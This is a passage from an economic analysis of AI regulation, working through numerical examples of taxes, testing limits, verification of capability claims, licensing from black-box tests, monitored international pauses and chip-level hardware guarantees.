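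The stakes can be smaller if each developer has little influence on the overall assessment of risk. McLean and Postlewaite find that small additional payments can restore honesty when participants are "informationally small", meaning roughly that one participant's evidence adds little to what the others know together. This might describe hundreds of companies reporting faults in the same released model. It is a poor description of a few frontier developers, because one of them may be the only organization to have tested a system of a certain capability.

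Those few developers could also defeat the bets by staying silent about hazards. If both always reported clean results, both would win every bet, and one that discovered a hazard would lose its winnings and the 30 by reporting it first.

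## Developers who think the risk is lower than the regulator does

A developer and a regulator can see the same evidence and still disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers such fears overblown. If a developer agrees with LeCun and its regulator agrees with Hinton, the developer has no hidden evidence to report, but the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

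*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem with one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or run a beta test on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce public information about the system's harm. In the second period, the developer either releases the system or withdraws it.

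The developer is a monopolist, so the price captures each user's whole benefit. Each user causes some harm to every household and to the developer itself. The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither changes its estimate in response to the other's.

### Taxes on realized and expected harm

Suppose there are 9 households and the system is worth 10 to each user. In the second period, society expects each user to cause harm of 1.05 to each household and to the developer, or 10.5 in total, so a release would lose society 0.5 per user. The developer expects harm of just 0.2 to each party and cares only about its own share, so without a tax it expects to gain 9.8 per user.

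The regulator could make the developer pay for the harm that households actually suffer. If the developer shared society's beliefs, it would expect to pay 9.45 and to suffer harm of 1.05 itself, so it would not release the system. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that with shared beliefs, this tax leads to the best decisions about both testing and release. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only 1.8 and still expects to gain 8.

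Multiplying the tax by 5.5 would stop this developer. But it would also stop a developer that shared society's beliefs from releasing a system with an expected harm of 0.5 to each party, even though society would want that system released. And no multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm before the release. If *N* is the number of households, *s* is society's estimate of the harm to each party and *d* is the developer's estimate, the right tax per user is

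*T = Ns + (s − d)*

The first term of the tax covers the harm to households, and the second corrects for the developer's optimism about the harm to itself. In the example, the tax is 9.45 + 0.85 = 10.3, and the developer expects to lose 0.5 per user, the same as society.

The regulator needs to know *d* to calculate this tax. If it asks, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism, because a higher *d* means a lower tax:

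| Second-period rule | Tax the developer expects per user | Its expected gain per user | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Tax on realized harm | 1.8 | 8 | Yes |
| Belief-corrected tax, honest report of 0.2 | 10.3 | −0.5 | No |
| Belief-corrected tax, false report of 1.05 | 9.45 | 0.35 | Yes |

Any report above 0.7 would make a release profitable.

The correction is large here because the developer suffers a tenth of the total harm. A newer version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), lets the developer's exposure vary, and the second-period correction disappears if it is zero. In a country with millions of households, a company's own share of harms such as fraud would be tiny, but it could be much larger in a disaster that destroyed the company too.

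The regulator can also use a simple tax to get the right decision in the second period, without asking developers what they believe. It can tax away the entire price of 10 if it opposes a release and charge nothing if it favors one. A developer that expects any harm to itself will then withdraw the system whenever the regulator wants it to. Choosing how much testing to allow in the first period is harder.

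### How many people should take part in a test

Consider a riskier system that is either harmless or does harm of 4 per user to each of the ten parties. Society thinks that the two are equally likely, so it expects to lose 20 − 10 = 10 for each person in the test. An informative test reveals which is true, and if the system is harmless, releasing it in the second period is worth 10 per household. Suppose that a test on a share *m* of households is informative with probability √*m* and that the two periods matter equally. Society then wants to maximize

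*5√m − 10m*

The best test covers 6.25% of households.

Now compare a developer that shares society's beliefs with one that thinks the system is 90% likely to be harmless. The regulator does not know which it faces. It can charge a tax for each person in the test, or it can limit the test's size:

| First-period rule | Test chosen if the developer thinks 50% | Test chosen if the developer thinks 90% |
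|---|---|---|
| No tax or limit | 100% | 100% |
| Tax of 18 per person | 6.25% | 28.7% |
| Tax of 27.6 per person | 1.6% | 6.25% |
| Limit of 6.25%, no tax | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The optimistic developer wants a larger test because it expects good results and worries less about harm to itself. With a tax of 18, its test is so large that, by society's estimate, no test would be better. A tax of 27.6 corrects the size of its test but makes the other developer's test too small. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best single tax balances these errors across the possible types of developer, so it generally does not achieve the optimum.

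A limit on test size works because both developers want a test at least as large as the socially optimal one, so both test on exactly 6.25% of households. After the test, the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The developer always wants to release a system that the regulator approves, because the developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears only part of the harm. The regulator therefore reaches the social optimum without learning what the developer believes.

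A tax can achieve the same result as a limit if it is discontinuous. The regulator could charge nothing for a test of the right size and confiscate the gains from a test of any other size. The paper's case against taxes therefore applies only to a constant charge per user. Unlike a limit, though, a tax works only if the developer can pay it. Both taxes in the table exceed the price of 10, so a developer that could pay no more than its sales revenue could not pay either one.

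### Whose beliefs define the optimum

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the developer's optimism counts as a mistake by definition. If the developer were right in the first example, withdrawing the system would sacrifice a gain of 8 per user to avoid an imagined loss of 0.5. A regulator that averaged the two estimates, giving the developer's just 6% of the weight, would approve the release. The proof that a limit is optimal gives no reason to think that the regulator's estimate is correct.

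The model also has only one developer. With several developers, a limit would still not require reports, so they would have nothing to gain by misreporting their beliefs. But the regulator would have to decide whether one developer's test results should affect the limits on its rivals, and a developer might wait for others to bear the cost of testing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Callander and Li, who find that competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms that know more about a technology than it does.

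A test must also produce results that the regulator can trust, and the developer must be able to withdraw the system afterwards. If a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can only weigh the expected benefits against the expected harms and allow or forbid it.

The paper's conclusions have changed along with its model. The first version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, and favored combining tests with liability when testing was cheap. The 2026 version still gives liability a role where developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages.

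### When the developer may learn more than the regulator

A developer's optimism may also come from something it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer and a regulator that start with the same beliefs. The developer learns privately as its technology advances. It can stop at any point but cannot undo its progress. The regulator does not know what the developer might learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the highest expected payoff in the worst case.

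Suppose the developer can advance a technology to any level from 0 to 100, and both sides initially think it is 60% likely to be beneficial. If it is beneficial, the developer and the public each gain 1 per level. If it is harmful, each loses 1 per level, and at level *l* the public loses a further 0.1*l*².

At 60% confidence, the public would want the developer to stop at level 2.5. But the developer would go to level 100, and the public's expected loss would be 380. A tax of 0.25 per level would stop a developer that remained 60% confident, but not one whose confidence rose to 65%. In that case, the public's expected loss would be 295, even after counting the tax revenue.

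Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee for taking part, adding no further tax as development advances, and imposing a hard limit. In the example, the fee is 1 and the limit is level 5:

1. A developer that learns nothing expects to gain 1 by reaching level 5, so it is willing to pay the fee. Learning can only increase its expected gain, so it will take part whatever it might learn.
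2. The fee does not depend on how far the developer goes. A developer that becomes pessimistic therefore has no financial reason to continue, and if it wants to stop, the public wants it to stop too.
3. The limit stops a developer that is confident enough to continue when the public would not want it to.

The regulator's expected payoff is at least 1, the amount of the fee. The limit is higher than the public's preferred 2.5 because the regulator also counts the fee, which captures the developer's expected gain. Asking the developer what it has learned would not improve the guarantee, because in the worst case it has learned nothing.

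A tax that rises too slowly can expose the public to a particularly dangerous pattern of learning, in which each stage that passes without a disaster raises the developer's confidence just enough for it to continue. This pattern is plausible for rare, severe hazards, where a long period without accidents is only weak evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a tax that rises steeply enough also prevents unlimited losses, and they describe the hard limit as the extreme case of such a tax.

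### Prices against quantities

The choice between taxes and limits is a version of a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1974. A planner can set a price and let firms choose quantities, or set the quantity itself, but only firms know their costs. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that setting the quantity is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in quantity.

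Suppose the marginal benefit of *q* months of safety testing is 30 − 10*q*, and the marginal cost is *c* + *q*. The regulator knows only that *c* is equally likely to be 6 or 10. It could require 2 months of testing, which is right on average, or pay 10 per month and let the developer choose:

| Private cost *c* | Best amount of testing | Testing under the requirement | Testing under the payment |
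|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 1.8 months | 2 months | None |

The requirement loses 0.18 compared with the best outcome, and the payment loses 18. If the two slopes were reversed, so that costs rose steeply and benefits fell slowly, the payment would be better. Limits are probably better for catastrophic risks, because a little too much development or too wide a release could do enormous harm.

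In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, prices fail because the regulator does not know what the developer believes about harm to others. They note that Jean-Jacques Laffont studied a related version of Weitzman's problem in 1977 and also found that prices must correct for differences in beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator knows less than Weitzman's planner, because it does not even know how likely the developer is to learn one thing rather than another.

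### What a limit leaves unused

A limit that protects the public from weakly justified optimism also blocks development when the optimism is well founded. If the developer in Koh and Sanguanmoo's setting becomes 90% confident for good reasons, the public would want it to reach level 40, where the expected benefit to the public is 16. The limit of level 5 reduces that benefit to 3.75. A developer that is only 65% confident also has to stop at level 5.

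A carefully designed tax could separate the two. Suppose the tax on each additional level is *l*/(10 + *l*), and the developer forms its beliefs before it starts. A developer that is 60% confident will stop at 2.5 and one that is 90% confident will stop at 40, as the public would want. But the regulator has to know how much the developer stands to gain. If success is worth 2 per level to the developer instead of 1, the developer that is 60% confident will continue to level 40, and the public will expect to lose 56 before counting the tax. With a limit of 5 instead, the public would expect to break even before counting the fee. Winning an AI race could be worth much more to a developer than a regulator realizes, which strengthens the case for a limit.

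The regulator can recover some of the lost benefit by moving the limit as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it gets the best guarantee by basing the limit on its own information and ignoring the developer's claims. In a newer version, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025), they find that this is the only robust scheme a regulator can run without committing itself in advance. The public's gain from it depends on the regulator's expertise. A regulator that learns slowly will hold back good technologies for longer, and one that becomes too optimistic will raise the limit too far.

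Both pairs of papers compare their proposals to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The UK's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. But *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds little empirical evidence that they are good policy. Available studies suggest that sandboxes benefit participating companies, but do not show whether anyone else benefits from the resulting innovations. Real sandboxes also typically relax existing rules for participants, so even a successful one would be weak evidence for the strict limits in these models.

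## Verifying claims about capability, safety and compliance

Enforcing a limit on development requires inspectors who can tell when a developer exceeds it, and applying a rule that depends on capability requires a way to establish what a system can do. The earlier sections assumed that developers could report any type, so the mechanism had to remove the reward for lying. Evidence can make some lies impossible, and when it does, several of the limits described earlier no longer apply.

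Suppose a pause costs the leader 40 and is worth 60 to the follower. If both figures are private, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee every worthwhile deal between such a pair. This changes if an auditor can inspect the leader's accounts, so that the leader cannot claim more than its true cost. The regulator can then set the price at the cost the leader claims and let the follower accept or refuse. An honest leader breaks even, and one that claims less loses money on any deal. The follower can't affect the price, so it should accept whenever the pause is worth more than 40 to it. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, every worthwhile pause happens, and the payments balance. However, the leader gains nothing, so it may not bother to open its accounts to the auditor. Singh and Wittman (2001) show more generally that partial verification can make efficient trade possible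 where it otherwise would not be.

### Which lies the evidence rules out

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced the standard model of partial evidence. An agent of type *θ* can claim to be any type in a set *M(θ)*, which always includes *θ*. The regulator has no evidence if every set contains every type, and complete proof if each set contains only the true type.

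Between these extremes, the revelation principle can fail. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells Green and Laffont's example of this, which can be applied to safety licensing. Suppose developers have safety grades of 1, 2 or 3, and the regulator wants to license grades 2 and 3. With misleading paperwork, a developer can pass for one grade better than it is, but not two.

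If the regulator licenses everyone who claims grade 2 or better, grade 1 developers will claim grade 2 and be licensed. If it licenses only those who claim grade 3, grade 2 developers will claim grade 3 and be licensed, while grade 1 developers can't make that claim. The second rule licenses the right developers, but only because grade 2 developers lie. No scheme that relies on reported grades alone can produce the same outcome with everyone reporting honestly.

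Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules out such cases:

*if θ′ is in M(θ) and θ″ is in M(θ′), then θ″ is in M(θ)*

The condition requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The safety grades violate it, because grade 1 can pass for grade 2 and grade 2 for grade 3, but grade 1 cannot pass for grade 3. When the condition holds, the revelation principle applies, so the regulator can achieve any feasible outcome with a scheme that makes honest reporting optimal.

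Strausz shows that the principle also holds without the condition if the regulator separates what developers say from what they have to show. A grade 2 developer could then admit its grade, and the regulator would license it if it produced the grade 3 paperwork. Grade 1 developers could also claim to be grade 2, but they could not produce that paperwork. Schemes with payments need their own analysis. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) concede in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"* that their earlier attempt to adapt the nested range condition to payments contained a mistake.

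### Proving that a system is not too capable

Suppose AI systems have capability level 1, 2 or 3, and the regulator wants to impose light, medium and strict duties on them respectively, which cost a developer 0, 10 and 30. A capability test can prove that a system has at least a certain level, but not that it has no more, since a developer can deliberately make its system fail. A complete record of the computing power used in training can show that a system is unlikely to exceed a certain level, but not that it reached that level.

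| True level | Levels the developer can claim with a capability test | Levels it can claim with a compute record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

Both kinds of evidence satisfy the nested range condition, so we only need to check whether developers would report honestly. With only the capability test, they would not, because a level 3 developer can claim level 1 and save 30. The test stops developers from overstating their systems' capability, but the regulator is worried about them understating it. Without payments, no scheme based on this test can both get honest reports and impose heavier duties on more capable systems.

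One remedy is to impose the strictest duties by default and relax them for developers that prove they need less. But a capability test can't prove that, so all developers would face the strictest duties. If the three levels are equally common, the unnecessary duties cost 16.7 per developer on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy here only because developers' reports don't affect their duties.

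Adding the compute record fixes this. A level 1 developer shows its record and gets light duties, a level 2 developer gets medium duties, and a level 3 developer has no record that would lighten its duties. Because a developer's duties depend only on its own evidence, showing its most favorable record is a dominant strategy.

In practice the bound would be loose. A developer that used a lot of computing power on a disappointing system would face strict duties that the system didn't warrant. The bound also moves, because better algorithms let developers build stronger systems with the same computing power. A regulator that didn't lower its thresholds would eventually assign medium duties to level 3 systems. The record also can't establish the bound if the developer left out a second cluster, so the regulator has to know where all the chips are.

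The capability test is much more useful if the regulator can pay developers. It could offer 10 to any developer that proves level 2 and accepts medium duties, and 30 to any that proves level 3 and accepts strict duties. Level 1 developers can't collect either payment because they can't pass the tests. But the regulator needs outside money, an average of 13.3 per developer in this example, and more if it isn't sure how much the duties cost. Paying developers for having dangerous systems would also be awkward to defend.

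### Audits after the decision

A regulator may have to act on a claim before checking it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize that several applicants want. The regulator awards it based on their claims and later learns the truth about the winner. If the winner lied, the regulator can destroy at most a share *c* of the prize's value. This share can also account for uncertain detection. If an audit catches half of all liars and the regulator then revokes the whole prize, *c* is 0.5.

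The penalty limits how much the regulator can favor good claims. An applicant of the worst type must win at least 1 − *c* times as often as one of the best type, or it will lie.

Suppose two developers want a single permit for a large training run, and each is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a careful developer always beats a careless one and ties are random, an honest careless developer wins a quarter of the time. By claiming to be careful, it would win three quarters of the time and keep half the value on average, which is worth 0.375 of a permit. So it lies. To keep it honest, the regulator has to let careless developers win some of these contests:

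| Share *c* that the regulator can destroy | How often a careful developer can beat a careless one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.67 or more | 100% |

These figures make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium, as in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, but not a dominant strategy. With *c* at 0.5, a careless developer that knew its rival was careful would win one time in six by being honest. It would do better by lying, because it would win half the time and keep half the value. In this example, the regulator can make honesty dominant with a fairly small reduction in the careful developer's chance of winning, from 83% to 75%.

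With a continuous range of types and few applicants, the best rule awards the prize to the applicant with the highest claim but restricts how high or low a claim can be. With many applicants, the regulator shortlists everyone above a single bar, adds some applicants from below it, and draws the winner at random. Without the random element, all applicants below the bar would lie.

### Checks before the decision

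If the regulator can check claims before it decides, it can refuse the permit to a liar altogether. The question is then how to save on checks. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) find the best rule for a regulator that has one object to give away, cannot use payments, and can learn any applicant's true value by paying for a check. They call it a favored-agent mechanism:

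1. The regulator names one favored applicant and a threshold in advance.
2. If nobody else reports a value above the threshold, after subtracting the cost of checking them, the favored applicant gets the object without a check.
3. Otherwise, the regulator checks whoever has the highest report, again after subtracting the cost. That applicant gets the object if its report was true, and somebody else gets it if not.

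Suppose three developers want the permit, the public value of giving it to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. The best threshold is then 32, so another developer has to report a value above 40 to challenge the favored one. There is no challenge 16% of the time.

No developer can gain by lying. A developer that exaggerates to make the highest report will be checked and lose the permit. If nobody challenges the favored developer, it gets the permit whatever it reports, and if somebody does, it has to pass a check. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do, which makes it dominant in the sense used here. Ben-Porath and colleagues call it only "almost dominant" because some applicants lose whatever they report, but a small change to what happens after a failed check removes that qualification.

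Gibbard's theorem does not apply, because the regulator already knows that each developer wants the permit. It doesn't know which developer deserves the permit, but it can check that. The rule would not help to choose a common length for a hold, because in that case the developers' preferences are private.

All else being equal, the regulator should favor the developer that is most expensive to inspect, so developers that can influence this cost may gain by raising it. In the example, a developer that isn't favored wins the permit 31% of the time. If it made its systems so opaque that a check cost 18 instead of 8, it would become the favored developer and win 35% of the time. A regulator could avoid this by setting a standard inspection cost, but it would then carry out some unnecessary checks.

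The mechanism also depends on checks that always reveal the truth. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how few people a verifier has to check to get honest reports of competence, and finds the problem much harder when the checks are noisy, as tests of AI systems are.

### Paying for what developers actually do

A developer's work can reveal some of its private information. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen consider a planner that wants to divide tasks among several participants so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Only the participants know how fast they are. If the planner has to fix the payments before the work starts, no scheme in which honesty is a dominant strategy can guarantee a finishing time below twice the best possible. But if it can pay after seeing how long each task took, it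 can achieve the best possible time.

Nisan and Ronen's example has two participants and three tasks. Suppose the participants are developers and the tasks are safety evaluations that a regulator needs before a release. The days required are:

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Developer 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best plan gives evaluation 2 to developer 2 and the others to developer 1, and finishes everything in 60 days. The regulator reimburses each developer for the days it actually worked, then adds a bonus that falls by 1 for each day until the finish. To calculate the finishing time for a developer's bonus, the regulator uses that developer's actual times and the other's declared times.

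Developer 1's bonus is −60 if it declares its times honestly and works at full speed. If it tries to avoid evaluation 3 by claiming to need 200 days for it, that evaluation goes to developer 2, the work finishes on day 100, and developer 1's bonus falls to −100. If it claims to need only 4 days for evaluation 2, it is assigned all three evaluations, takes 85 days and receives −85. If it declares its times honestly but works slowly and takes 100 days, it receives −100.

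Declaring honestly and then working at full effort is the only dominant strategy. A rival's slow work can't hurt an honest developer, because the bonus depends on the rival's declared times. Mezzetti's payments could not make honesty a dominant strategy because they applied to interdependent values, whereas here each developer's speed is a private cost.

Negative bonuses would drive developers away, but the regulator can instead pay each developer a bonus equal to the number of days its participation saves. Developer 1 would get 200 and developer 2 would get 25, on top of 115 days' reimbursement. The regulator can also scale the bonuses down, because reimbursement covers a developer's costs exactly and so even a tiny bonus makes honesty and full effort worthwhile. But if the regulator reimbursed slightly too much for each extra day, a tiny bonus would no longer prevent dawdling.

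This approach suits work that a regulator wants done well. It is less useful for a dangerous ability that a developer wants to hide, because the regulator would have to offer the developer a reward for displaying it that outweighs the burden of the resulting duties.

### Black-box tests and the trouble with checklists

Often the regulator can't see the training records or the model's internals, and can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. Singh and colleagues propose a licensing scheme that works from these outputs alone. Each provider chooses its licence from a set, and only compliant providers should expect to earn back their entry fee.

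A provider's type here is its evidence distribution, the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable set of licences exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

A checklist shows why mixtures matter. Suppose each test of a chatbot has one of three results: the chatbot helps with a cyberattack, helps with a biological weapon, or does neither. The regulator requires each kind of failure to occur in fewer than 10% of tests.

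| | Cyber failures | Biological failures | Passes the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0% | 16% | No |
| Model H | 16% | 0% | No |
| G or H, chosen at random for each query | 8% | 8% | Yes |

Neither model complies, but a provider that switches between them at random does. The regulator can't solve this with cleverly designed licences:

1. To keep out G and H, every licence must be worth no more than the fee, on average, to a provider of either one.
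2. The average value of a licence to the random mixture is the average of its values to G and H, so that is no more than the fee either.
3. But the mixture passes the checklist, so some licence should be worth more than the fee to it.

An honest provider whose single model fails 8% of the time in each way produces the same evidence, so the regulator has to either exclude that provider or accept the mixture.

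Each requirement would have been fine alone, because the models that fail at least 10% of cyber tests form a convex set, and so do those that fail at least 10% of biological tests. But a provider is non-compliant if it fails either requirement, and the union of two convex sets usually isn't convex. The same problem affects rules based on a system's worst performance across groups of people.

The regulator can widen the non-compliant set until it is convex. In the example, this means requiring the two failure rates to total less than 10%, which excludes G and H but also a model that fails 6% of the time in each way. Or the regulator can choose a looser rule whose non-compliant set is already convex, such as a combined limit of 20%. This would admit every provider that passes the checklist, but also G and H. Singh and colleagues' theorem does not determine which error is worse. For catastrophic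 risks, excluding some acceptable systems is probably the better choice.

Their experiments illustrate both halves of the result. A provider that mixed three prohibited distributions equally got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested against each distribution separately, but not from one that tested against all mixtures of them. In another experiment, image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, the compliant classifier's licence reached the maximum, while the non-compliant classifier never recovered its fee.

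The model covers each provider separately, so a provider's best decision about whether to enter does not depend on what rivals do. In a real market, competition would change what a licence is worth, and a fee that deters a non-compliant provider with many rivals might not deter a monopolist. The guarantee also assumes that the system behaves the same way during and after testing, and that providers care about expected profit. A developer that values winning a race more than selling its service might willingly pay the fee and forfeit it.

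### A monitored pause between two countries

Between states, the claim to verify is usually that nobody is secretly breaking an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. In the illustrative example, each country's payoffs before paying for monitoring are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
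|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance secretly | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, advancing is better than pausing by 0.7 if the rival pauses and by 0.4 if the rival advances. Advancing is therefore a dominant strategy, and the game is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the single-round race.

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month. If it exposes a secret advance within a response window of *w* months, the other country restarts its own program and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If the finding comes too late, the cheat gets 3.2. The amount of monitoring has to satisfy two conditions:

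1. The chance of escaping detection for *w* months is *e^(−mw)*. A country whose rival complies expects 1.0 + 2.2*e^(−mw)* from cheating and 2.5 from complying. So compliance requires *e^(−mw)* to be at most 1.5/2.2, which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.
2. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Since it would get 1.0 without an agreement, it will join only if 27*m* is at most 1.5, which means that *m* can be at most 0.0556.

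Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. That gives the leader 12 months to respond to a secret advance. But computing power continues to double every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later will catch up faster:

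| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible until month 31.8, when the time left in the planned 36-month pause would be too short for a secret program to catch up. If it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement.

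Even with enough monitoring to sustain a pause, compliance isn't a dominant strategy. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed detects a secret advance in time in only 32% of cases. A country that expected its rival to cheat would get a payoff of about 0.73 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing, before monitoring costs, so it would cheat too, and mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

At the minimum, a breakout would also still have a 68% chance of success. The threat is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes, but few governments would be comfortable relying on it. Reducing that chance to 10% would require 0.19 findings per month even at the start, and each country would lose 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5.

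The dates depend heavily on the inputs, and Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. A two-month delay in restarting brings the last date forward from month 18.9 to 10.9, and so does computing power that doubles every three months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement is never possible at the baseline cost. Verified safety research by both countries during the pause could instead extend cooperation to month 25.5 by making it more valuable.

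Some of the model's assumptions matter more than its numbers. It assumes that findings are always true and public, so neither country has to decide whether to believe an ambiguous report. It also assumes that the leader's own secret advance always leaves the follower 12 months to respond. If that window shrank in the same way, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Finally, the model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's calibration a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced systems first.

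The threat to restart has to be credible too. The payoffs assume that a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's separate simulation of AI development, the chance is 80% when both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

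### Chips, data centers and tamper-resistant hardware

Computing power is the easiest thing for inspectors to check, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

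If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The size limit on unmonitored clusters therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval requirement.

Authorities would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training new systems or just running old ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access at first, because tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips still have to be developed. They also acknowledge that the capability of systems trained with a given amount of computing power rises rapidly, so their plan also restricts research into better algorithms. Such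 research leaves far less physical evidence than a data center does.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes one form the on-chip mechanisms might take. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done, and could also limit what it did next. Commercial chips already had some security features at the time, but manufacturers had designed them for lower stakes and under pressure to release products quickly.

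Rival states would also worry about hidden weaknesses in each other's designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the casing that protected the processors.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they examine one in a thousand and always recognize a compromised chip, their chance of finding at least one is:

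| Compromised chips | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing preparations for a large secret training run, but it offers almost no protection against the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie think may require only one compromised device.

Better monitoring also creates security risks that Gan's model leaves out. As Gan summarizes their argument, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data center isn't training a forbidden system may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, what the country's military uses them for, and where to aim an attack.

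In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 per unit, and the formulas imply that an agreement is impossible from the first day if the cost exceeds 47. If each unit of monitoring also exposed secrets worth more than 20 to either country, there would be no agreement. Hardware that revealed only whether a chip had followed the rules could reduce both the monitoring cost and the loss of secrets, which makes it more valuable than cheaper ordinary inspections.

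## Accepting an equilibrium in place of a dominant strategy

Gan's monitored pause deters cheating only while each country expects the other to comply, so compliance is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. A designer who accepts this weaker guarantee can use a scheme that is both efficient and budget-balanced in a Bayesian equilibrium, a combination that requiring dominant strategies generally rules out. But developers may not hold the beliefs that the scheme assumes, and they may settle on an equilibrium the designer did not intend.

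### Paying for the average effect on others

Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published the best-known scheme of this kind in 1979. A Groves mechanism pays each developer what the others report the decision is worth to them. The expected-externality mechanism instead pays each developer what its report is worth to the others on average, given the odds of their types. For a report of *θᵢ′*, developer *i* earns

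*Gᵢ(θᵢ′) = E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, θⱼ)]*

where *d* is the efficient decision and *E* is the average over the other developers' types. The others finance this payment in equal shares, so developer *i*'s net transfer is

*tᵢ = Gᵢ(θᵢ′) − Σₖ≠ᵢ Gₖ(θₖ′) / (n − 1)*

Csóka gives the same rule, apart from a constant that no report affects. The transfers always sum to zero, because the others pay what each developer receives. Developer *i* cannot influence what it owes the others, and its own expected value plus *Gᵢ* equals the expected total value of the decision. An honest report is therefore its best choice if the others are honest and the designer uses the correct probabilities.

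Suppose two developers each value a safety measure at +3 or −1, with equal odds. Adopting the measure is efficient unless both value it at −1.

| Report | When the measure goes ahead | Average value to the other developer |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Always | ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 |
| −1 | Only if the other reports +3 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 |

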